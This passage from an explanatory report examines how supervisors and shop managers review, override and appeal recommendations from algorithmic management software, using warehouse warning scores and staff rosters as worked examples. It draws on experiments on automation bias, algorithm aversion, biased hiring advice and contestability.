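A more direct approach is to disable the "approve" button until the supervisor has opened the scan timeline. This adds perhaps 20 seconds a case, or 20 minutes for 60 warnings. But he can open the timeline and close it without reading it, and the software would still record that he had opened it.

A manager will find it harder to get around a question that he can answer only by looking at the record. The screen could require him to mark the hours in which the worker's rate fell and choose a likely cause: slow work, a device fault, other duties or unknown. That might take a minute and a half each time, or 90 minutes for the whole list. He can still select "slow work" every time, but he will at least have seen that the rate dropped when the worker changed scanners.

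The wording of the question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that first drew up a plan. One group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better, or even worse.

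Like the writing plan, the warehouse score rests on assumptions that a supervisor can check, though a writing plan is very different from a disciplinary warning. The score measures the worker's speed fairly only if her scanner worked and she spent her recorded hours on tasks that produce scans. One question about those two conditions would probably help the supervisor judge the score more than a page of prompts would.

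The check also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A timeline that marks gaps and changes of scanner is therefore more likely to help than a raw log of thousands of scans.

### Withholding a recommendation when the data are poor

Sometimes the software shouldn't give a score. The employer could set a rule that no score appears if, for example, more than a tenth of a worker's hours are missing from the data or her scanner reported a fault. Instead of "73, propose warning", the supervisor would see "No score: scanner fault on Wednesday, four hours missing". He would have to investigate the case himself or let it go, and the worker should get no warning unless he decides to give one.

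Withholding the number also helps because people who receive AI advice rarely admit that they don't know. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake suspended judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7%. A supervisor who sees 73 may feel that he has enough to decide on, even though nobody knows how fast the worker was.

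The amount of extra work depends on how often the rule applies. If it removes the score from ten of the 60 cases and a proper check takes ten minutes, the supervisor needs 100 minutes for those ten. He can avoid this work by dropping all ten cases without a check, which protects workers from undeserved warnings but also excuses real problems. A supervisor who can edit records could delete some of a friend's hours to make her score disappear. The employer can also defeat the rule by setting the limit so high that the rule never applies.

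The screen has to show why a score is missing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons a system may withhold advice, including model uncertainty, task difficulty and user characteristics. A supervisor who sees only a blank may assume that the software found nothing wrong, and the scores that do appear may look more reliable than they are.

### Showing the case for and against

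The software can also list the facts that support a warning beside those that count against it. For the worker with the faulty scanner, one column would show her speed of 60 and the threshold of 75. The other would show that her rate recovered when she changed scanners and that her customer rating was average for the team. Each entry should link to the record behind it. Reading both columns might add a minute per case, or an hour for 60 cases.

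Showing people an alternative answer doesn't reliably help them find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Bansal and colleagues found a similar result when they added an argument for the second most likely answer.

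Another method in the same study avoided this imbalance by having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. The supervisor could similarly answer "Was the scanner working?" and "Did she have other duties?" before considering whether a warning is fair.

The two columns won't work if the supervisor reads only the one he agrees with, or if the designer fills the second with trivial points that make the warning look stronger. Both columns also omit anything that nobody logged, so the screen should include a space for what the supervisor knows and a question about whether the worker has had a chance to explain.

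### Sending uncertain cases to a fuller review

The employer can save time by reserving the ten-minute check for cases that need it most. A case might qualify if the score is within three points of the threshold, if data are missing, if the warning could lead to dismissal, or if the supervisor's first judgement differs from the software's recommendation. A second supervisor would then examine the evidence without seeing the first supervisor's judgement or the recommendation, and talk to the worker.

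The best argument for using disagreement as a trigger comes from *Beyond AI advice* (2026). It compares the usual method, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, with one in which the person and the AI judge independently and a tiebreaker decides if they disagree. Across more than 50,000 human choices, the independent method outperformed people who received advice with an explanation, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin toss. People given advice weren't good enough at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and they adopted right ones too rarely.

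The method relies on the person and the software making different mistakes. A supervisor who was on the floor when a scanner failed has information the software lacks, so his disagreement is a useful signal. He loses that advantage if he knows the team only from the dashboard.

If 12 of the 60 cases go to fuller review at ten minutes each, the second supervisor needs two hours, on top of the two hours the first spent recording his judgements. The employer has to provide that time, or the review will become another sign-off. A supervisor can easily avoid a referral by agreeing with the score. Several triggers make this harder, but none will catch a wrong score that the software reports with high confidence, based on apparently complete data, when the supervisor has no reason to doubt it.

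### What happened with biased recommendations

In most of these experiments, the software made scattered mistakes. Errors that consistently harm one group are more serious. Two large hiring experiments tested whether a human reviewer corrects such errors, and they produced very different results.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally well qualified, two White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. After these exclusions and the loss of some trials to a technical error, 1,526 trials remained.

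Participants favoured White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, about 90% of participants' selections had a White majority, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, about 91% had a non-White majority. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations, with no statistically significant difference.

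Hiring experience made no detectable difference. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand shifted choices away from the stereotype by about 13%, but no individual comparison was significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

The qualified candidates behind the 90% figure were equally good, so participants who followed the AI didn't have to ignore evidence that one was better, and even a slight nudge could settle the choice. The bias was visible only across a series of recommendations. A supervisor who examines warnings one at a time has the same difficulty, because each warning may look reasonable even if the software keeps flagging people who train colleagues.

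In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany for an experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 decisions, each time choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an adding task or played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

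About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the two groups that saw grades which kind of AI they had. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

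The weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. A small influence in the same direction on every decision can shift the overall result even if reviewers often disagree with the software, so an override rate of nearly half wouldn't prove that they had corrected its bias.

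In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A supervisor who approves warnings but doesn't hear about later appeals also can't learn whether those decisions were right.

### Supervisors who know their workers

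Participants in both hiring experiments judged strangers from short summaries. A supervisor may have worked with someone for years and so have much more information to weigh against a score. The closest field evidence on experts with detailed information comes from admissions at a selective US university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted the chance of admission about equally well but put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

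Showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed widely. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about the applicant's background. The university used the score to help officers decide what to read first, and didn't admit or reject anyone automatically because of it. The warehouse software, by contrast, proposes a specific action, which may also be the default.

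The admissions experiment therefore suggests that the 90% from the résumé study overstates how much a score influences an experienced supervisor who knows the worker well and has time to think. It is less reassuring about a supervisor who has just taken over a night shift of 80 people and has two minutes per case, because his situation is closer to the résumé screeners'. It also doesn't show that the officers decided correctly, since they may have ignored useful information along with the arbitrary differences between the models.

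Knowing a worker also gives a supervisor reasons to be lenient with her. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm's rating of her customer relations. About 60% used the rating when it was high, but only 42% when it was low. Managers who worried more about damaging their relationship with the employee were more reluctant to use the low rating. The worry would probably be stronger with a real colleague.

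Letting managers adjust the final score didn't make them more willing to use a low rating. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood the calculation. But using a rating more often doesn't mean they judged it better. And if every supervisor sets different weights, workers doing the same job will face different standards. The warehouse could let supervisors try other weights to see what drives a score, while keeping the official weights the same for everyone.

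Screens that ask for a judgement before showing the recommendation may suit supervisors better than they suited people looking at photographs of meals, because supervisors have local knowledge to record. But the software can't distinguish that knowledge from favouritism. The short explanation in the second step should therefore give a fact that someone else can check, such as "she trained a new colleague on Tuesday", rather than "she's a good worker", which could reflect either.

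### Rejecting good advice after one visible error

Designs that encourage managers to doubt recommendations can lead them to doubt too much. Lee and colleagues summarise early experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even though it still outperformed the human alternative. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money by overriding advice that was usually better than their own choices. Gaudeul and colleagues also call this algorithm aversion, although the study didn't test whether a visible error had caused it.

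Suppose the program's Saturday forecasts are off by an average of eight customers an hour and the shop manager's guesses by 15. Then one Saturday the forecast doesn't account for the street market, and she has a terrible afternoon with only three staff. If she replaces every later forecast with her own guess, each decision will seem sensible to her, but her rosters will get worse because the local knowledge that helped her on the day of the market gives her no advantage on an ordinary Saturday.

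This kind of distrust can greatly reduce accuracy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers gained more accuracy by accepting correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. Rejecting everything after the first mistake would therefore have made them less accurate overall.

General warnings about errors may make the problem worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting to test whether warnings could stop people from adopting an AI's biases. Stressing how often the AI was wrong worked better than giving the same information as an accuracy rate. This helps when people trust a system too much, but a manager who is still angry about Saturday's forecast already knows that forecasts can fail.

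The shop manager needs to know what went wrong and which other recommendations it affects. The program could report that nobody had entered the market as a local event and that the next one is in four weeks. For the warehouse, the software could list everyone who used the faulty scanner, so that the supervisor rechecks those scores and doesn't dismiss the rest. If the shop manager has been recording her own estimates before seeing the roster, the program can also show how her forecasts and its own compared with actual customer numbers over the past three months. Reading that takes less than a minute, and she may find that her forecasts are more accurate than the program's on market days but less accurate on all other days.

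## Changing the result through overrides and appeals

A supervisor who decides that a warning is undeserved still has to correct it in the software. Depending on how the employer set up the software, he may be able to change an input, a rule or weight, a constraint, or only the final result. His choice determines how much of the problem he fixes and how many people the change affects. He will also miss some mistakes, so workers need a way to challenge results.

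### Correcting the cause or cancelling the warning

If the supervisor cancels the proposed warning for the worker with the faulty scanner, he changes only the final result, and her false speed of 60 stays in the system. It will count against her again if the employer averages scores over three months or dismisses people after several low weeks.

Correcting the input works better. The supervisor can mark the hours on the faulty scanner as invalid, so that the software calculates her speed from the remaining hours. He shouldn't just type in a higher speed, because nobody knows exactly how fast she worked. If the recalculated speed comes to 70, her score rises from 73 to 78, which is above the threshold of 75, and the software withdraws the proposed warning. The record should keep the old figure beside the new one, with his name and reason.

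Suppose the software then finds three other people who used that scanner, and the fault cost each of them five points of score:

| | Recorded score | Corrected score | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 71 | 76 | Her warning, already issued, is no longer justified |
| Worker B | 76 | 81 | She qualifies for a bonus that starts at 80 |
| Worker C | 82 | 87 | Nothing |

Worker B's score was above the threshold, so she was never on the supervisor's list, and even a careful review of the warnings would not have found her.

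A correction can also affect people who never used the scanner. If the software flags the ten lowest scores instead of everyone below 75, the next-lowest scorer replaces each worker who leaves the list. The supervisor should investigate that person as a new case, since her own work hasn't changed.

Changing a weight affects everyone, and it can hide a mistake in the data. If the employer cut the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised the weight on attendance to 0.4, the worker with the faulty scanner would score 24 + 36 + 16 = 76. She would avoid the warning, but the false 60 would stay in her record and almost every other score in the warehouse would change. A supervisor should therefore be able to test and propose a new weight, but someone responsible for the whole warehouse should decide whether to adopt it.

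Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* gives the example of an algorithm that understaffs the opening shift because it doesn't account for all the work involved. Changing the rule that converts customer numbers into staffing levels would be better than having a manager add someone by hand every morning. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings made them more satisfied and reduced their later adjustments. They were often good at avoiding the worst model, though they didn't always choose the best one.

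### Adding a fourth worker on Saturday

The program now forecasts 120 customers between two and three o'clock on Saturday, but the labour budget still allows only three workers for that hour. The shop manager wants a fourth, who has to work at least four hours, so she schedules someone from one until five.

The program should treat her choice as fixed and recalculate the rest around it. Technically, it adds a constraint that this person works this shift, then searches for the best roster again. It also needs a reason to leave other shifts alone, or it may return an equally good roster in which ten people work different days. One way to do this is to penalise changes:

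total penalty = penalty for understaffing and other faults + (penalty per change × number of other shifts changed)

If the penalty per change is high, the program leaves most of the week as it was. If it is low, the program may rearrange several people's days for a tiny improvement.

The four hours have to come from somewhere. If the employer lets her move hours between days, the program can show two ways to find them before she commits to either:

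| | Proposed roster | Move hours from Tuesday | Increase the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on Saturday, 2 to 3 p.m. | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Customers per worker in that hour | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff on Tuesday, 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Customers per worker per hour on Tuesday | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| Hours over the original budget | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Whose hours change | Nobody's | One worker moves from Tuesday to Saturday | One worker gains four hours |
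| Who has to agree | Nobody | The worker | The worker and the area manager |

Moving the hours looks sensible here because of rounding. The program forecasts 50 customers an hour on Tuesday morning, and 50 ÷ 24 is 2.08, so the formula requires three workers even though two would be only slightly too few. But if the Tuesday worker can't come in on Saturday, someone else will get the shift and the Tuesday worker will lose four hours' pay. The manager needs to see that loss in the preview, along with the staffing levels.

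Sometimes no roster can include the manager's choice and still satisfy every rule. The program should then tell her about the conflict rather than quietly drop her change or break another promise to fit it in. When no roster is possible, the care-home program in *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* first turns groups of hard constraints into soft ones, which it may break for a penalty, and tries again. If that fails, it turns to individual requests for leave or particular shifts. A manager who had fixed a Saturday shift in such a program would need to know whether a colleague had lost a day off as a result.

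An override can also affect rosters after the week it was meant for. The care-home program learned its constraints from 36 months of rosters that the home's manager had revised. A program that learns this way has to distinguish one-off changes from lasting rules. The simplest remedy is to let the manager mark each change as "this week only" or "from now on".

Existing products offer some of these controls. In Workday, users can multiply a forecast to allow for a season or an event, change the opening hours, and set labour budgets by day or week. A button then converts the forecast into staffing requirements and overwrites any existing ones. Before pressing such a button, a manager needs to know whether it will erase her manual changes.

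### Which limits should stay

The program should enforce some limits even when the shop manager has a good reason to override them. If the only available fourth worker closes the shop late on Friday and the roster would give him less rest than the law requires, the program should block the roster from being published.

Several US cities and one state have passed Fair Workweek laws since 2015 to make schedules more predictable. According to *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025), employers must generally publish schedules two weeks ahead, leave 9 to 11 hours between shifts on consecutive days, and pay a premium for late changes unless the worker consents in writing. If the shop manager adds the Saturday shift on Thursday, the preview should include the premium. The software should also ask the worker for consent directly, because a box that the manager ticks on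 the worker's behalf would be too easy to misuse.

Other limits can be lifted by the people they protect or by those who set them. Only the worker should be able to change her stated availability. If the shop manager asks for a larger labour budget, the area manager can approve it, but has to answer before the roster goes out. If the limit is a company preference, such as having two experienced people on every shift, the shop manager should be able to set it aside and record why.

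This arrangement works only if the program contains the right limits. Lynn and colleagues looked at the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour law and 23 mentioned specific Fair Workweek provisions. The websites didn't explain how the features worked. The researchers also interviewed 38 people, including regulators, employers' lawyers, managers and workers. Their accounts suggest that official guidance is often too imprecise to turn into software, and that vendors may have too little financial incentive to build in local rules. A manager who knows that her city requires eleven hours' rest should therefore be able to raise the program's nine-hour minimum, but only someone who has checked the law should be able to lower it.

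Overrides that hurt a worker also need limits. A supervisor who lowers a score or issues a warning that the software didn't propose should have to give evidence, and the worker should have the same right to appeal.

### Designing the override screen

If the supervisor can approve a warning with one click but has to fill in a page to reject it, rejecting the six undeserved warnings in his list of 60 might take half an hour, while approving them would take a few seconds. Approving and rejecting should take about the same effort. Making both a single click would encourage him to approve warnings without reviewing them, so it is better to ask for a short reason either way.

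Reason codes make this quick. For a rejection, the supervisor might choose "device fault", "other duties" or "explanation accepted", and for an approval, "checked with the worker" or "checked the scan record". The software shouldn't preselect a code, because a busy supervisor will leave it unchanged. The supervisor also needs an "other" option and a line of free text for details such as which scanner failed and when. Codes can also start the right correction. "Device fault" could trigger the search for other people who used the scanner, and "other duties" could prompt the supervisor to enter the missing training hours. The employer can also analyse the codes for recurring problems.

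Before a manager confirms a change, the preview should show whose scores will change, which warnings and bonuses depend on them, and whether the payroll program has already used the old figures.

A decision is easy to undo until it reaches the worker. If the software holds each warning for an hour before sending it, the supervisor can correct a mistake with almost no effort. After that, the supervisor can still withdraw the warning, but the worker may have read it and is owed a correction and an explanation. A published roster is harder to reverse because people arrange childcare and second jobs around it.

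Some changes are beyond a manager's authority. For example, if a stopped conveyor lowered everyone's speed, the manager may want the speed threshold suspended for a week. The software should let the manager send that request, with the evidence, to a named person who can grant it, and should hold the warnings until that person replies. The reply needs a deadline, because otherwise the manager will soon learn that escalating a case only delays it.

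The screen also needs a deadline for the supervisor and a safe default if he misses it. A warning should lapse, because the worker shouldn't be punished for the supervisor's failure to respond. The supervisor could then excuse his friends by ignoring their cases, so a second manager should see which warnings lapsed. A roster can't lapse, since staff need to know when to work. The program could alert a deputy the day before the roster is due. If the deputy doesn't respond either, it could publish a draft that meets every legal limit and respects everyone's stated availability.

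### Why people accept software they can adjust

Giving people control over an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of relying only on their own. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

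In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they couldn't change its forecasts. If they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and if they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control they needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
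| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People were about as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, and the differences between the three limits were not statistically significant. With the ten-percentile limit, those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of only five.

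In the third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts. For the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who couldn't, and limiting the size of the adjustments made no detectable difference to their satisfaction. But those who adjusted freely made larger errors than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged.

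Participants chose their own method for the second round. Those offered limited adjustment did better than those offered free adjustment, because they stayed closer to the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that organisations may have to let people make some forecasts worse so that they don't reject the model altogether.

This is useful advice for an employer whose managers ignore a good demand forecast, but it doesn't show that the managers would oversee the software well. In the experiments, the model generally predicted better than the participants, who had no information that it lacked, so they usually did best by leaving its predictions alone. A supervisor reviewing warnings has to find the software's mistakes and correct them fully. If he could adjust scores by only two points, he could raise worker A from 71 to 73, feel that he had been fair, and still send her a warning. Dietvorst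 and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the difference between acceptance and oversight more directly. They gave 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, the same task and a choice between estimates from a model and from another person, which the participants knew were equally accurate. When participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

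The participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't just signing off, but they changed the wrong ones or changed them by the wrong amount. They adjusted the least accurate quarter of the estimates slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts. The experiment shows that freedom to change a result is of little use to someone who can't tell which results are wrong. It can't show how a supervisor who had seen the scanner fail would perform, because the participants had no facts beyond those the model used and no feedback on their accuracy.

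Other evidence suggests that adjustment can help. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals. About 74% chose the model if they could adjust it by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51% if they couldn't change it. Showing how the model worked made no significant difference to this choice. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average, while participants who could adjust it freely were off by 100. Most people didn't improve on the model, but 68 did, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. If managers like the software more after an employer adds an "adjust" button, that doesn't show whether they correct its errors. To find out, the employer has to compare their changes with what actually happened.

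### Following a worker's appeal

Worker A's warning went out before anyone noticed the scanner fault. She may be the first to suspect it, because she remembers the scanner repeatedly logging her out. But if the notice she receives says only that her performance was below the expected level, she has nothing to check. She needs to know that the employer used a score, which week and measures it covers, who approved the warning, and how to object and by what date.

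She then has to dispute the facts. If she can see her scan record, she can mark the hours when the device failed and explain what happened. She can't prove the fault without the device logs, which the employer holds, so the employer should have to check them. Until it does, the warning shouldn't count towards dismissal or cost her a bonus.

Someone other than the supervisor who approved the warning should review it. The reviewer should talk to the worker, examine the evidence, and have the authority to cancel the warning, correct the score and order payment. A reviewer who can only recommend these changes has to persuade someone else to make them, which may be hard if that person is the supervisor who made the mistake.

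*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) quotes two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who argue that people should have a right to human review whenever an AI system assisted a decision, even if a human made it. The employer may object that a person has already reviewed the case, but Worker A's case supports Thomas and Miller. If her supervisor approved the warning unread, the appeal may be the first time anyone considers the evidence.

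Some complaints are about the software's design, such as how it counts training, rather than one result. *Conceptualising Contestability* also describes a proposal from Deakin University in Australia for procedures that would let people challenge an algorithm's design. In a warehouse, a union or works council could bring that challenge on behalf of everyone affected.

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) considers several routes for appeal, including internal reviews, complaints procedures, and tribunals or courts. Software can produce so many decisions that the courts could not handle every appeal. People could also object through the software itself, but the lack of human contact might make the process seem less fair. An employer could let workers lodge an appeal on a screen and then have the reviewer speak to them.

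If worker A wins her appeal, the employer still has to repair the harm. It should remove the warning from her file, recalculate her score, and correct any copies in other systems, such as a list of people eligible for promotion. If she lost a Sunday shift because of the warning, the employer can pay her for it or offer her another shift. It should also pay worker B the bonus she missed, without waiting for her to appeal. Worker B received no warning and may not know that the scanner was faulty, so she would probably never appeal.

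Appeals about rosters have to be much faster. A worker who loses Tuesday's hours gains little from a review that ends two weeks later. She needs an answer from the manager before the roster goes out, and a slower review if her hours keep falling over several months. The software should keep earlier versions of the roster, or she will have trouble showing what she lost.

Researchers call systems that people can challenge in this way contestable. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites a definition of contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", which includes the period before anyone uses them. It also describes a design framework, drawn from a literature review, of five system features and six development practices. Nobody had validated the framework at that point, and much of the other work on contestability consists of definitions and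 proposals. The appeal process described here is therefore supported more by argument than by tests of how many wrong decisions it reverses.

### Involving workers before the roster exists

An appeal also depends on someone being willing to complain. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021), in *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, found that even asking for a day off can be difficult. They built a tablet app that let care workers in a German retirement community request shifts off. If requests clashed, the app notified the workers involved, who could withdraw a request or settle it in person. A central planner remained legally responsible for the roster but agreed to change it only as far as the law required.

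One team used the app for nine months. Eleven people entered 105 requests in total, 26 of them from one person, and five others entered none. Nobody used the feature for settling clashes. One worker saw her partner only every second weekend but made just one request. She didn't expect her colleagues to mind if she asked for time off to go to a Christmas market, but said she was too proud to ask. Others didn't plan that far ahead.

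The app had no space for reasons, so that people could keep their private lives private. Some workers still wrote reasons in the old paper notebook because they wanted others to see that a request was important. The researchers chose this small team partly because its members got on well, so workers in a divided team might be even more reluctant to ask. A scheduling program that gives free shifts to whoever requests them will favour people who find it easy to ask. The manager may know who never asks, and can use an override to give that person a free weekend.

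Leaving the whole schedule to workers can also fail. *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (2022) describes a failed attempt in which a head nurse published a draft with a few shifts filled in and relied on the staff to complete it together. Workers who build a full roster have more control, but they also take on the planner's work.

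Workers can also help shape the rules the program follows. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) had 25 shift workers build models of their own preferences. Each worker repeatedly chose between two schedules, and the software calculated how much weight they gave to features such as total hours or working the same days each week. They did the same for rules about who should get a shift, such as the most senior person or someone who had received too few hours. Their schedule preferences differed widely, but they agreed more about which rules were fair.

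That pattern suggests that the program could store each person's schedule preferences separately while the workforce agrees on one set of rules for sharing out shifts. Workers said the exercise helped them discover what they wanted and made them feel empowered. Using the models to produce actual rosters was still a goal for later work, so the study can't show whether schedules would improve.

Stored preferences also go out of date. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, repeats a warning about "fossilised preference models" trained on old data. It also asks how a system should decide when preferences conflict, and who is accountable if it gets this wrong. To keep preferences current, an employer can give each one an expiry date and ask the worker again when it passes. A named manager still needs to settle conflicts, and should explain the decision to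 the worker who loses out.

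## When managers' overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse

A manager who can change a roster or cancel a warning can also make the result worse. In the laboratory experiments on adjustable forecasts, people often made good forecasts worse, but they usually had no information that was missing from the model, while managers at work sometimes do. The results of several field studies of managers overriding real recommendations depend heavily on what the managers knew and what the researchers counted as a good outcome.

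### When an override pays

Call an override right if it leads to a better result than the recommendation would have, and wrong if it leads to a worse one. Suppose a share q of a manager's overrides is right, each right one gains g, and each wrong one costs c. The average override is then worth:

q × g − (1 − q) × c

This is above zero when:

q > c ÷ (g + c)

Suppose a manager's change to a shift gains the shop £60 when she is right and costs it £40 when she is wrong. Her overrides break even if 40 ÷ (60 + 40), or 40%, of them are right. If 50 out of 100 are right, the shop gains £1,000, and if only 30 are right, it loses £1,000. She can be wrong more often than right and still help, because a right override gains more than a wrong one loses. If a right override gained £40 and a wrong one lost £60, she would have to be right more than 60% of the time to help.

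If each override also takes £10 worth of the manager's time, the break-even share rises to (40 + 10) ÷ 100, or 50%.

An average can also hide two different kinds of override. Suppose 30 of her 100 overrides are for days with a local event, and she is right about 24 of them. The other 70 are for ordinary days, and she is right about 21. Overall she is right 45% of the time, and the shop gains £500, not counting the cost of her time. But the event-day overrides gain £1,200 and the ordinary ones lose £700. Her employer would do best if she made only the event-day overrides.

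### The employer's gain and the worker's

The values of g and c depend on whose gains and losses they include. Suppose cancelling an undeserved warning saves the employer £60, because it avoids upsetting a good worker, and cancelling a deserved one costs the employer £40 in continued poor work. For the employer to gain overall, the supervisor again has to be right more than 40% of the time.

The worker has more at stake than the employer. If an undeserved warning would cost her a £300 bonus, a correct override gains £360 in total. A wrong one might cost £60, including £20 of extra work for her colleagues. The share of overrides that must be correct to break even therefore falls to 60 ÷ (360 + 60), or about 14%. A supervisor who considers everyone affected should then cancel some warnings that he thinks are probably deserved. These figures are invented, and money is a crude measure of the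 harm an unfair warning does, but the threshold will fall whenever the worker has more to lose from a mistake than the employer does.

Employers and workers can want different things from a roster. If a shop manager overrides the roster to cut a quiet Tuesday shift, the shop may save £60 in wages, but the worker loses the same amount. Judged by the employer's figures, the override would be correct.

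### Store managers who override rosters

The closest evidence to the shop manager's situation comes from a large grocery retailer that uses an AI tool to forecast demand and schedule staff. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2024), in the Harvard Business School working paper *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, analysed five years of administrative data from over 500 stores to find out whether head office should let managers override the tool. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, presents the work as a study of how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. This supports leaving managers some discretion, but the claim is only that overrides can raise productivity, and many individual overrides could still be useless or harmful.

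Labour productivity is roughly output per hour worked. It rises when the same staff serve more customers, but also when a manager cuts an hour without losing sales, so higher productivity doesn't mean that workers are better off. Two other chapters of the dissertation, both written with Raman, suggest that they may not be. In one, on the Fair Workweek laws, Kwon and Raman argue that flexible scheduling may be a key driver of productivity in stores. In the other, they find that inconsistent schedules can lead to more lateness and absence. They argue that such schedules may help managers match staff to demand but may harm employees' well-being and performance. A manager who overrides the roster every week to follow demand could raise sales per hour but lose part of the gain to absences and leave her staff unable to plan their lives.

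Company records of overrides need careful analysis because managers choose when to override. Suppose a shop loses £20 in sales to long queues on an ordinary day. On a chaotic day it loses £200, or £120 if the manager adds a worker. If she overrides the roster only on chaotic days, the records will show losses of £120 on the days she intervened and £20 on the others. A simple comparison would make her overrides look £100 worse than leaving the roster alone, even though each one saved £80.

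Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar stores, seasons and days of the week. But they can't fully adjust for facts that only the manager knew, and those facts are the main reason to let her override the software.

### Experiments that gave managers discretion

An experiment can largely avoid the problem by varying managers' discretion. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of replacement car parts, which tested how profit changed when the merchants who decide which parts to drop from the range could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

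Although the merchants' overrides reduced profitability overall, they increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising. The losses came from mature and declining products. One likely reason is that a tool trained on past sales has little data to use when a product is new, while a merchant may have noticed that a certain car is becoming popular locally. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, since growing products differ from mature ones in other ways too. Still, a complete ban on overrides would have prevented the gains on growing products as well as the losses on the rest.

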